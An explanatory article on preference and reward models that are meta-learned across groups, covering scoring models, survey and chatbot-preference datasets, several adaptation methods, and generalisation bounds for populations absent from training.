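# How preference models meta-learned across groups perform on populations missing from their training

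## Preference models, groups and what counts as an unrepresented population

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which response or answer a person or group will prefer. Developers use preference models to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a preference model to the choices. They then adjust the language model until it produces responses that the preference model scores highly. A preference model used this way is usually called a reward model.

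An ordinary preference model scores answers the same way for everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a subjective question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. A model that cannot tell people apart can always give the majority's answer, which fails 49 per cent of them every time, or give each answer some of the time, which fails everyone about half the time. An adaptive preference model is meant to avoid this choice. It learns from many groups of people, then uses a few answers from a new group to predict the rest. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), which presents an early method of this type, uses "group" for any collection of agents, so a country, a demographic category and a single person all qualify.

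### From scores to choices

Models of pairwise choice mostly rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If one response scores 2 and the other 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the first 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73 per cent, since only the difference matters. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 3 means 95 per cent. The model is trained to assign scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible.

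Researchers personalise the model by letting the score depend on the person or group as well. Suppose half the population has a score difference of +2 for some pair of responses and the other half −2. Members of the first half pick $y$ 88 per cent of the time, and members of the second half 12 per cent. A single score fitted to everyone's choices gives a difference of 0 and predicts 50 per cent, which is wrong for everyone. The prediction would be the same if nobody preferred either response. Barreto and colleagues treat the gain from personalising as a game. In this example, a player who must choose a response before learning who will judge it can expect to please the judge 50 per cent of the time, while a player who chooses afterwards can expect to do so 88 per cent of the time. The two players do equally well when people agree.

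### A group's answers and a person's choices

Research on adaptive preference models has two targets. One is the distribution of a group's answers to a survey question, for example 40 per cent choosing the first option and 30 per cent the second. Zhao and colleagues express this distribution as preferences by treating each answer option as a response and the share of the group that chose it as its preference score. The other target is the pairwise choices that one person makes between chatbot responses.

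Reproducing the disagreement within a population is a different task from predicting which side a particular person takes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that success at one does not establish success at the other. For example, a model can match the distribution of a nation's answers and still have no suitable answer for a particular citizen.

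The two targets need different measures. For answer distributions the usual measure is a similarity between 0 and 1, averaged over questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, number the $N$ answer options of a question in their natural order and compute

$$1-\frac{W(P,G)}{N-1},$$

where $P$ is the model's distribution, $G$ is the group's, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance: the least work that turns one distribution into the other, if moving all the probability one step along the scale costs 1. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, instead use 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance,

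$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+G),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. This version ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale, a model that puts everything on "a fair amount" earns 0.67 by the Wasserstein formula and 0 by the Jensen–Shannon one.

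Neither number means much without a baseline. Take a group that splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four ordered options. Three possible predictions earn these similarities (with logarithms to base 2):

| Prediction | Wasserstein version | Jensen–Shannon version |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 (no information) | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 (backwards) | 0.67 | 0.61 |

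A model with no information about the group scores 0.8, and one that predicts the reverse of the group's opinions still scores above 0.6. The useful measure is therefore how far a model's score exceeds that of a simple guess.

Predictions of pairwise choices are measured by accuracy. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the person's chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. Even a perfect model usually scores well below 100 per cent because people choose inconsistently. If the true score difference between two responses is 1, for example, it predicts the choice correctly only 73 per cent of the time. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the model's confidence, so a correct prediction made with 51 per cent confidence counts as much as one made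 with 99 per cent.

Both measures are averages, so a model can score well on them while failing particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct an extreme case in which two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8. The model correctly predicts the population average of 0.5 but is off by 0.6 for each group.

### Groups as tasks

Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning problems, called tasks, so that it can learn a new one from only a few examples. Here, each task is predicting one group's preferences. In a training step, the program might pick a group, such as Americans aged 65 and over, and show the model that group's answers to some questions as context examples. The model then predicts the group's answers to other questions, and the program compares these predictions with the real answers and corrects the model before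 moving to another group. To test the model on a new group, researchers give it context examples from that group and compare its predictions with answers they held back, without correcting the model.

This approach relies on patterns that groups share. Suppose that in the training groups, support for stricter gun laws goes along with worry about climate change. The model can then use a new group's answer on guns to help predict its answer on climate. If the two opinions do not go together in the new group, this inference is misleading, and the model cannot detect the problem until a context example contradicts the pattern.

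Theorists model shared regularities with a task distribution, a probability distribution from which the training groups are assumed to be drawn. The set-up of Barreto and colleagues draws a person first, then a set of prompts for that person, then two responses to each prompt, and finally the person's choices. They distinguish predicting new choices by people who supplied training data from predicting the choices of anyone in the population, and they aim at the second, harder goal. "The population" here means whoever the distribution covers. They note that the average over everybody, which the ordinary model learns, is a good target only if the distribution represents the intended users, which in practice it may not.

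For some data, the idea of a task distribution hardly applies, because researchers listed groups such as "women", "Southerners" and "Republicans" rather than drawing them at random from a set of possible groups. These groups also overlap, since one respondent can belong to all three. A test that leaves out Southerners therefore keeps many Southerners' answers in training under other labels, unless the researchers remove those respondents from every group. Groups defined by country overlap less.

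### Who is in the data

Four datasets recur in this research, and each leaves out different people.

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Santurkar and colleagues took its 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021, and they sorted the respondents into 60 demographic groups by traits such as age, religion, income and party. Pew recruits the panel's members, who number about 10,000, by writing to a random sample of postal addresses, and it phones households without internet access or lends them tablets.

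GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, has 2,556 questions, of which 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Both surveys aim for nationally representative samples in each country, and the World Values Survey requires at least 1,200 adults per country. For each question, the dataset gives the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer, so it doesn't show disagreement between groups within the country.

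*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records live conversations in which 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and rated the responses of 21 language models in late 2023. The often-repeated figure of 75 countries refers to where participants were born. All of them speak English and do paid tasks on Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews White, Western and educated. The census-matched samples from the United Kingdom and the United States had 300 people each, together two fifths of the total, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later experiment on personalised models. Kirk and colleagues set up 33 country-specific studies for the remaining participants.

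The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, whom Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired through a data-labelling platform. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or region, and the researchers avoid calling it representative. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, also reports a separate survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 from each of the same countries, whom the polling firm YouGov recruited as nationally representative samples. Descriptions of the dataset often confuse the annotators with the survey respondents. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, describe it as a study with 15,000 participants. The dataset's main strengths are its share of comparisons in languages other than English (two thirds, against 1 per cent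 in PRISM) and the number of comparisons each annotator made (a median of 67, against 19 in PRISM).

The YouGov survey also gives a reason to be cautious about using countries as groups. Zhang and colleagues sorted responses to everyday prompts along two dimensions of value, one running from traditional and religious to secular, the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. These dimensions separate countries in the World Values Survey, but they did not separate them in people's choices between chatbot responses, even though people within each country differed widely. A model that has learned how nations differ on abortion or national pride may therefore have learned little about what their citizens want from a chatbot.

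People can also be present in a dataset while their preferences are missing. When a user writes about struggling with a loss, some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others would want a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, the believer still picks one, and the dataset records only a preference among secular replies. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, four responses sampled from a language model included none on the traditional side, or none on the security side, of their dimensions. Recruiting more believers would not help a preference model trained on such comparisons.

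### Three meanings of "new group"

Papers use phrases such as "unseen group" and "new user" for three situations that have little in common.

A held-out group comes from the same pool as the training groups, but researchers leave it out of training. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, took 200 Community Alignment annotators who had each supplied at least 50 usable English-language pairs, fitted their model on 140 of them, and adapted it to the other 60 with between 5 and 50 pairs each. All 200 came through the same platform and passed the same filters, so swapping one of the 60 for a training user would leave the experiment essentially unchanged. This interchangeability is why results on the 60 can generalize to similar annotators.

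An unrepresented population is one that the process used to select the training groups would never or almost never select. People who speak no English are an example for PRISM. Testing on a random held-out part of PRISM cannot show how a model performs on them, because the dataset cannot include them. Populations that are rarely selected can be large and familiar. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost nobody over 65 was among the crowdworkers who gave feedback for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, and they suspect that widowed and very religious people are hard to recruit through the same channels.

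Researchers can simulate an unrepresented population by withholding a whole region, for instance by training on PRISM without its African participants and then testing on them. This creates a task-distribution shift, a difference between the groups in training and the groups in use, and is a harder test than a random split. The simulation is imperfect because the African participants in PRISM are English speakers with Prolific accounts.

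In the remaining case, the model has no context examples from a population, only its name or a description. Durmus and colleagues put survey questions to a language model with the preface "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" The prompt includes no answers from that country, so the model has to rely on associations from its earlier training. These can be crude. When asked to answer as someone from Russia, the model assigned 73.9 per cent to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31 per cent of Russian respondents hold. Lacking example answers from a group is a separate problem from lacking training data about it. When Santurkar and colleagues tell a model to pretend to be a Democrat, it lacks only the examples, since Democrats are well covered in its training data, but for a small language community it may lack both.

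Good accuracy on held-out users is therefore evidence that the model will also be accurate for other users from the same source. Expecting similar accuracy in an unrepresented population requires assuming that a few answers predict the rest in the same way as they do in the training groups. If the model is given only the population's name, the assumption is instead that it associates the name with the right preferences. Either assumption may hold for a given population, but holding out users at random does not test them.

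## How the models are trained across groups and adapt to a new one

Adaptive preference models differ mainly in what changes when a new group supplies its first answers. One design adds the answers to the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Another takes a gradient step, a small correction to some of the model's parameters, from a starting point learned during training. The third fits a short list of weights for the new group and keeps everything else fixed.

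### Examples as part of the input

Group Preference Optimization, the method of Zhao and colleagues, adds a small separate network to a language model. The language model stays unchanged and only converts text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text's content. To make an embedding, the researchers join a survey question to one of its answer options, run the text through the language model, and average the vectors it computes for the words and word fragments. A question with four options yields four embeddings, and the researchers pair each one with the share of the group that chose that option.

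Embeddings keep the input short. Written out, a question with its options can take dozens of words, but an embedding and its share occupy a single position in the small network's input. The network is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, in which the computation at each position can draw on other positions. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training group at random.
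2. Split its data at random into context examples and targets. The number of context examples also varies at random, from 10 to 100 in the experiments, so the network gets practice with small and large sets. All options of a question go to the same side, since three shares out of four would give away the last.
3. Give the network the embeddings and shares of the context examples, but only the embeddings of the targets, with a zero in place of each share. The network predicts the missing shares.
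4. Compare the predictions with the true shares and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the error.

As a formula, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\underset{g,\,m}{\text{average}}\;\sum_{i>m}\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\,C\big).$$

In this expression, $g$ is the group, $x$ denotes embeddings and $y$ denotes shares. The context $C$ is the group's first $m$ data points, including both embeddings and shares, and the remaining points are the targets. The expression is the log-probability that the network assigns to the true target shares, averaged over groups and context sizes. Summing the log-probabilities of individual targets assumes that the targets are independent given the context. Zhao and colleagues also tried modelling the dependence between targets and saw no noticeable improvement.

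The network is a standard transformer with two changes. A transformer for text receives the position of each word because word order matters. The order in which a group's survey answers are listed should not matter, so the first change removes the position information. Without it, the network could no longer match each share to its embedding, so the two are combined into one input item. The second change is a mask, a rule about which items can draw on which others. Context items draw on one another, while each target draws only on the context, so the prediction for one question does not depend on which other questions are in the batch. The modified network scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a standard transformer in similarity to the groups' real answers.

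For a new group, the researchers run the network once on the group's context examples and rescale the outputs so that the shares for each question add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues also outline a version for pairwise choices, in which each context example contains two responses and the group's preference between them. To choose a reply for the group, a program would sample several replies from the language model, compare every pair, and keep the one with the most wins.

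Few-Shot Preference Optimization (*FSPO*; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model itself to adapt, without a separate network. It places some of a user's labelled comparisons in the prompt, ahead of a new question. The training data need only record which comparisons came from the same user. Training otherwise follows the familiar loop of drawing a user, drawing some of their comparisons as context examples and others as targets, and updating the model.

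The loss comes from an existing method for training language models on preferences. A language model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to any response $y$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be a fixed reference copy of the model, $y_w$ the response the user chose and $y_l$ the one the user rejected. Then

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

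where the prompt $x$ now includes the user's earlier comparisons. The quantity $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The loss is smallest when the shift reaches a set margin. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, the margin is 5, which means that the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 150. The same model can then predict a user's choices and write responses suited to that user.

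In an optional extra step, the model writes a description of the user based on the comparisons, then uses that description when it responds. Singh and colleagues train this step by rewarding descriptions that are close in meaning to the true one, which they have because their training users are synthetic. They generated more than a million preferences with publicly available language models, since collecting many comparisons from each of many real people is slow and expensive. They had a model list several viewpoints on a question and write responses from those viewpoints to make the data varied. They also added detail to any user description too vague to imply a clear choice, which made the data more consistent.

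The task distribution here consists of characters that language models wrote, so it covers a real population well only if those characters resemble that population. Singh and colleagues also point out that $N$ two-way choices carry at most $N$ bits of information about a user. Eight answers to a fixed set of comparisons can separate at most 256 kinds of people. Anything more specific that the model predicts about a new user has to come from patterns it learned in training.

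### A gradient step from a shared starting point

Meta Reward Modeling changes some parameters for each user, but very few. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write the score that user $i$ gives a response as a weighted sum,

$$r_{w_i}(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

All users share the same base functions $\phi_k$, each of which scores the response differently, but each user has their own weights $w_i$. Cai and colleagues mostly use two base functions, because adding more brought no noticeable gain, and compute them from the embeddings of an existing reward model.

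With only a handful of comparisons, weights fitted from scratch can end up at extreme values that suit those comparisons and nothing else. Cai and colleagues therefore use model-agnostic meta-learning, a general technique that Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. It searches for a starting point $w_0$ from which a small correction is enough. The loss for a user is the usual one for the Bradley–Terry model,

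$$\mathcal{L}_i(w;D)=-\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D}\log\sigma\big(r_w(x,y^+)-r_w(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response the user preferred. For each training user, the program splits the data into a support set $D_i^s$, which plays the part of the context examples, and a query set $D_i^q$ for checking the result. In the experiments the support set held 10 per cent of the data and the query set 90 per cent. The inner loop adapts the weights to the user:

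$$w_i=w_0-\alpha\,\nabla_{w}\mathcal{L}_i(w_0;D_i^s).$$

The outer loop then improves the starting point:

$$w_0\leftarrow w_0-\beta\,\nabla_{w_0}\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(w_i;D_i^q).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the step sizes. The outer loop updates the base functions in the same way. The full method also gives extra weight to users whose preferences the model predicts badly. The outer loss uses the adapted weights $w_i$, but the program differentiates it with respect to the starting point $w_0$, so it must track how each $w_i$ depends on $w_0$. Training therefore favors starting points from which the model predicts well after adaptation.

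To illustrate the inner step, suppose one base function rewards detail and the other warmth, with starting weights of 0.6 and 0.2. A new user picks a response that scores 1 lower on detail and 1 higher on warmth than the alternative. Under the starting weights, the score difference is −0.4, which gives this response a 40 per cent chance of being chosen. With $\alpha=0.5$, the gradient step moves the weights to about 0.3 and 0.5, which raises the score difference to +0.2 and the predicted chance to 55 per cent. This single comparison reverses the prediction, and the new weights also apply to every other pair of responses that differ in detail or warmth.

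The starting point can differ from the population direction, which is the single set of weights that best fits everyone in training without adaptation. It can fit everyone poorly before adaptation, provided that one step corrects this. If the step is small, though, the two are nearly the same, because adaptation hardly changes the weights. The settings that Cai and colleagues report suggest small steps. They take one inner step per user with Adam, an optimisation method whose first step changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.001 for PRISM. If a new user also gets one such step, it reverses a predicted choice only where the base functions produce very large scores or the two responses were almost tied.

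For a new user, the program starts at $w_0$, takes one or a few steps on all the comparisons the user has supplied, and stores the resulting weights.

### Shared features with newly fitted weights

Barreto and colleagues use the same weighted sum but fit the new user's weights without a learned starting point. They call the base functions reward features and compute them by replacing the final layer of a language model with one that outputs $d$ numbers for each response, one per feature. Training adjusts the network that computes the features together with a separate list of $d$ weights for each rater. Weights can be negative, so if one feature tracks length, a rater who dislikes long responses gets a negative weight on it.

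When a new user arrives, the program freezes the features $\phi$ and solves

$$w_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\log\Big(1+e^{-w\cdot[\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)]}\Big)$$

over the user's comparisons. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The problem is convex, which means that a search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Barreto and colleagues mostly use between 10 and 50 comparisons.

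The features are only useful for this purpose if training distinguishes between raters. Barreto and colleagues also tried fitting personal weights on top of an ordinary reward model, and the result was no better than with no adaptation. One likely reason is that a quality that half the raters like and half dislike, such as formality, cancels out in an ordinary model, so the model isn't trained to measure it. With too few features, the model cannot represent the raters' differences, but with too many it can turn into a separate model for each rater, which would leave little in common to carry over to anyone new.

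*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, has almost the same structure. It takes its idea from recommender systems, which use a table with a row for every user, a column for every item and cells for the scores. Almost all the cells are empty, but if a few underlying patterns generate every row, a program can fill in the rest. For chatbot responses, the table would need a column for every possible prompt and response, which is far too many to list, so *LoRe* replaces the columns with functions of the text. In its experiments, it keeps the embeddings of an existing reward model fixed, at 4,096 numbers each, and learns only a linear map from these to $B$ base scores. With 5 base functions and 643 PRISM training users, that comes to fewer than 24,000 trainable numbers.

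Unlike the reward-feature model, LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so a user's score is always a weighted average of the base scores. Suppose that one base function scores response A above response B by 2 and another by 0.5. Any user's difference must then lie between 0.5 and 2, which gives A a chance of between 62 and 88 per cent. With these base functions, LoRe cannot represent a person who consistently prefers B. In the reward-feature model, a weight of −1 on the first function and 0 on the second would put A's chance at 12 per cent. LoRe could represent such a person by learning an additional function that favours B, but training encourages this only if some training users share that preference.

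Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, independently arrived at the same weighted sum and worked on two practical difficulties. The first is that the features and weights are multiplied together during training, so the optimisation has many poor local solutions. They start the search from a matrix factorisation of the users' recorded choices, which already captures the main patterns, and penalise large weights. The second difficulty they note is that the solution is not unique, because any invertible change to the features can be undone by the opposite change to the weights without altering any prediction. A single feature therefore need not correspond to a recognisable trait such as politeness.

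The other difficulty is learning a new user's weights from few answers. After each answer, their program computes which weights are still plausible. It then shows the user the pair of responses for which the predictions from those weights could differ most from those of the current estimate. They report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. The program estimates only the uncertainty in the weights and takes the features as given. If a user's choices depend on something that no feature measures, the estimated uncertainty still shrinks with every answer.

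### Inferring a hidden user vector

Variational preference learning represents a user by a list of numbers, as the feature models do, but computes the list in a single pass instead of fitting it. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder takes a user's labelled comparisons $D_h$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid D_h)$ over a hidden vector $z$, which stands for whatever makes this user's preferences distinctive. A reward network takes a response together with $z$ and outputs a score. For each observed choice $c$, training maximises

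$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log p(c\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards hidden vectors that explain the user's choices. The second penalizes departures from a prior $p(z)$, which represents a user about whom nothing is known. When the comparisons are few or ambiguous, moving away from the prior improves the first term too little to offset the penalty, so the model treats the user as typical. The reward network need not be a weighted sum, which makes it more flexible than the feature models. The spread of $q$ indicates which further questions would be informative.

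This penalty can be too effective. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, cite evidence that with sparse data the method suffers from posterior collapse, in which the encoder's output barely depends on the user. They also object to LoRe and similar methods, because a single set of fitted weights gives no sign of how reliable it is. Their own method combines the two approaches. The encoder turns each comparison into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the method merges these into one distribution for the user:

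$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2},\qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Comparisons with a small variance count for more. The method then measures the distance from the user's distribution to each of $K$ shared reference distributions, one for each base function. It converts these distances into weights that add up to 1, giving nearer references more weight. Adapting to a new user takes only one pass through the encoder.

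The variance $\sigma_u^2$ produced by the merging rule is a limited measure of uncertainty because it falls with every additional comparison, whether or not the comparisons agree. Two comparisons with variance 1 and means of −3 and +3 produce a variance of 0.5, and so do two with means of exactly 0. Conflicting comparisons can still lower the confidence of predictions, because a mean halfway between two references spreads the weight over both, and the training loss makes predictions less confident when the base functions involved disagree. But this does not help with a user who lies far outside the references. For example, if the references are at −1 and +1 on a line, with equal variances and with weights proportional to $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$, a user at 0 gets 50 per cent of the weight on each reference and a user at +1 gets 98 per cent on the nearer one. A user at +5 gets practically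 100 per cent on the nearer one, so the most unusual of the three users is assigned to a single reference with the least ambiguity.

### What is settled before the new group arrives

| Method | Supplied by the new group | Learned in training | Changed for the new group | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Preference Optimization | Survey questions with answer shares | Small transformer | Nothing | Shares for other questions |
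| Few-Shot Preference Optimization | Comparisons in the prompt | Language model | Nothing | Predicted choices and written responses |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Comparisons | Base functions and starting weights | Weights, by one or a few steps | Scores for responses |
| Reward-feature model, LoRe | Comparisons | Features and the training users' weights | Weights, fitted with features frozen | Scores for responses |
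| Variational preference learning | Comparisons | Encoder and reward network | Nothing; the encoder computes a hidden vector | Scores for responses |

Methods that take examples as input learn a fixed prior, meaning a set of expectations about which kinds of groups exist and how common each is. The loss for Group Preference Optimization is lowest when the network's predictions equal the true probabilities of the targets given the context, across the training groups. Suppose that 90 per cent of training users choose the blunter of two replies 80 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent choose it 20 per cent of the time. Before seeing any answers, an ideal predictor gives a new user a 74 per cent chance of picking the blunt reply. The prediction falls to 62 per cent after the user picks the gentle reply once, and to 27 per cent after three gentle choices. It never goes below 20 per cent,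 however many gentle choices follow, because training included nobody gentler than that. A real network only approximates this ideal, and only for contexts like those in its training. The training loss does not constrain its output for other kinds of context.

Meta Reward Modeling gives every new user the same starting weights and the same base functions. The starting weights matter most when examples are few and steps are small, because the user's weights then stay close to them. The base functions limit which rankings the model can produce, however many steps it takes. With two base functions, the ranking of responses depends only on the ratio and signs of the two weights, so a single angle determines each user's ranking.

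In the reward-feature model and LoRe, only the features are fixed, so both can still fit a user well whose tastes combine those features in an unusual way, within LoRe's restriction on weights. They have difficulty with preferences that the features do not capture. For example, two replies might differ only in whether they address an older person by a respectful title. If no training rater's choices depended on this, the features may score the replies alike. The model then gives each reply a 50 per cent chance of being preferred by any user, whatever the weights and however many answers the new group provides.

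A model that receives only a group's name relies on whatever it already associates with that name, and it has no answers from the group to correct a wrong association. But those associations can include knowledge that 15 survey answers do not contain. Zhao and colleagues tried to combine the two sources by adding an embedded description of the group to each context example. This lowered similarity to the real answers from 0.946 to 0.926 when 80 per cent of the groups were in training. They suspect that the small network lacks the general knowledge to interpret a description of an unfamiliar group. With 22 groups in total, it had at most 18 descriptions to learn from. Without a description, the network predicts from the context examples alone, so two populations that give the same answers to those questions receive the same predictions for all the others.

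## What is guaranteed when the new group comes from the same distribution

Theorists can prove some guarantees for groups absent from training, provided that those groups come from the same distribution as the training groups. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) set the pattern for such proofs by defining an environment as a set of tasks and a distribution over them. The training data are collected by drawing $m$ groups, each treated as a task, independently from this distribution and then drawing $n$ examples from each group. The new group is another draw from the same distribution. In an early experiment that Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

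The guarantee compares two averages. One is the training loss $\hat L$, where loss means a score between 0 and 1 for how bad the predictions are, such as the share of choices that the model gets wrong. The other is the expected loss $L$ on a new group. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L\le\hat L+\varepsilon,$$

and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $m$ and $n$ grow. This holds for any task distribution, even one whose groups have nothing in common. In that case the training loss would be high, and the guarantee would correctly lead us to expect little better from the next group. The proof makes no demand on what the groups are like, but it does need independent draws from one distribution. Chen, Jose and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Limited Samples*, build the same condition into their definition of meta-learning, whose goal is to do well on any new task drawn at random from the same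 environment.

### Too few groups and too few examples

The gap $\varepsilon$ has two sources. With few groups, the training set may happen to contain an unusually easy selection. With few examples per group, the model may fit accidents in those particular answers. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, give each source its own term. In the notation used here, the average gap is at most

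$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\,I(U;Z)}\;+\;\underset{\text{groups}}{\text{average}}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_T^2}{n}\,I(W;Z_T)}.$$

$U$ is whatever the model learns across groups, such as reward features or starting weights, and $Z$ is all the training data. $W$ is what the model learns about a single group $T$ from that group's data $Z_T$. The mutual information $I$ measures how strongly what is learned depends on the particular sample. For losses between 0 and 1, the constants $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ need be no larger than ¼. If $U$ carries 10 bits of information about the training data, enough to single out one of 1,024 alternatives, the group-level term is 0.50 for 14 groups and 0.06 for 1,000.

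The example-level term disappears if training adapts the model on some of a group's data and scores it on the rest, as Meta Reward Modeling does with its support and query sets. Scores on answers held out from adaptation are already a fair measure for that group, so a shortage of groups is the only remaining reason the training loss could be misleading. The loss itself may still be high when there are few context examples.

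PAC-Bayes proofs replace mutual information with the distance between what the model has learned and a guess fixed before any data arrived. *A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning* (2013) is an early example. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (Rezazadeh, 2022) compares the bounds that followed and adds one that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1/m+1/n}$. With 14 groups and 14 examples from each, this expression is 0.38. Unlimited examples from the same 14 groups would lower it only to 0.27.

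### A bound for one predictor

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound for preference data. Their Proposition 1 takes one fixed predictor $c$ and data from $m$ raters, drawn independently from the population, who make $n$ comparisons each. Except with probability $\delta$, the predictor's average loss in the data differs from its expected loss over the population by no more than

$$\frac{g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\,v}}{3m},\qquad v=\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}},\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

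$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of average loss across raters. A "rater" here can also be a whole group.

For example, suppose the predictor mispredicts 20 per cent of choices in half of all groups and 40 per cent in the other half, so its expected loss is 0.30. The loss on each choice is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong, so its variance is 0.16 within each easier group and 0.24 within each harder one. The average of these variances, 0.20, is $V_{\text{within}}$. The groups' average losses, 0.2 and 0.4, have a variance of 0.01, which is $V_{\text{between}}$.

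The proof first averages each rater's $n$ losses into one number. This gives $m$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with variance $0.20/n+0.01$ in the example. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, then limits how far their mean is likely to differ from the true value. More answers per rater shrink the $0.20/n$ term but not the 0.01, because even a complete record of how the predictor does in 14 groups would not show whether those groups were typical. For fixed $m$, the bound therefore stays above a certain level however large $n$ is.

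For 95 per cent confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the example gives these bounds:

| Groups | 1 example each | 10 examples each | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The two smallest numbers of groups come from the first group-level experiments, in which Zhao and colleagues used 14 countries and 22 categories of Americans and trained on at most 80 per cent of either. If a predictor has an average loss of 0.30 over 14 randomly drawn groups, then by this bound its loss over the whole distribution could be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.50, and 0.50 is the loss expected from guessing at random between two responses.

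### Many raters or many answers

Developers usually have a budget for a fixed number of comparisons, and the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly drawn rater. Barreto and colleagues recommend moving toward this, but concede that it may not be feasible. In the example, 1,000 comparisons give a bound of 0.04 if 1,000 raters make one each, 0.06 if 100 raters make ten each, and 0.16 if 20 raters make fifty each.

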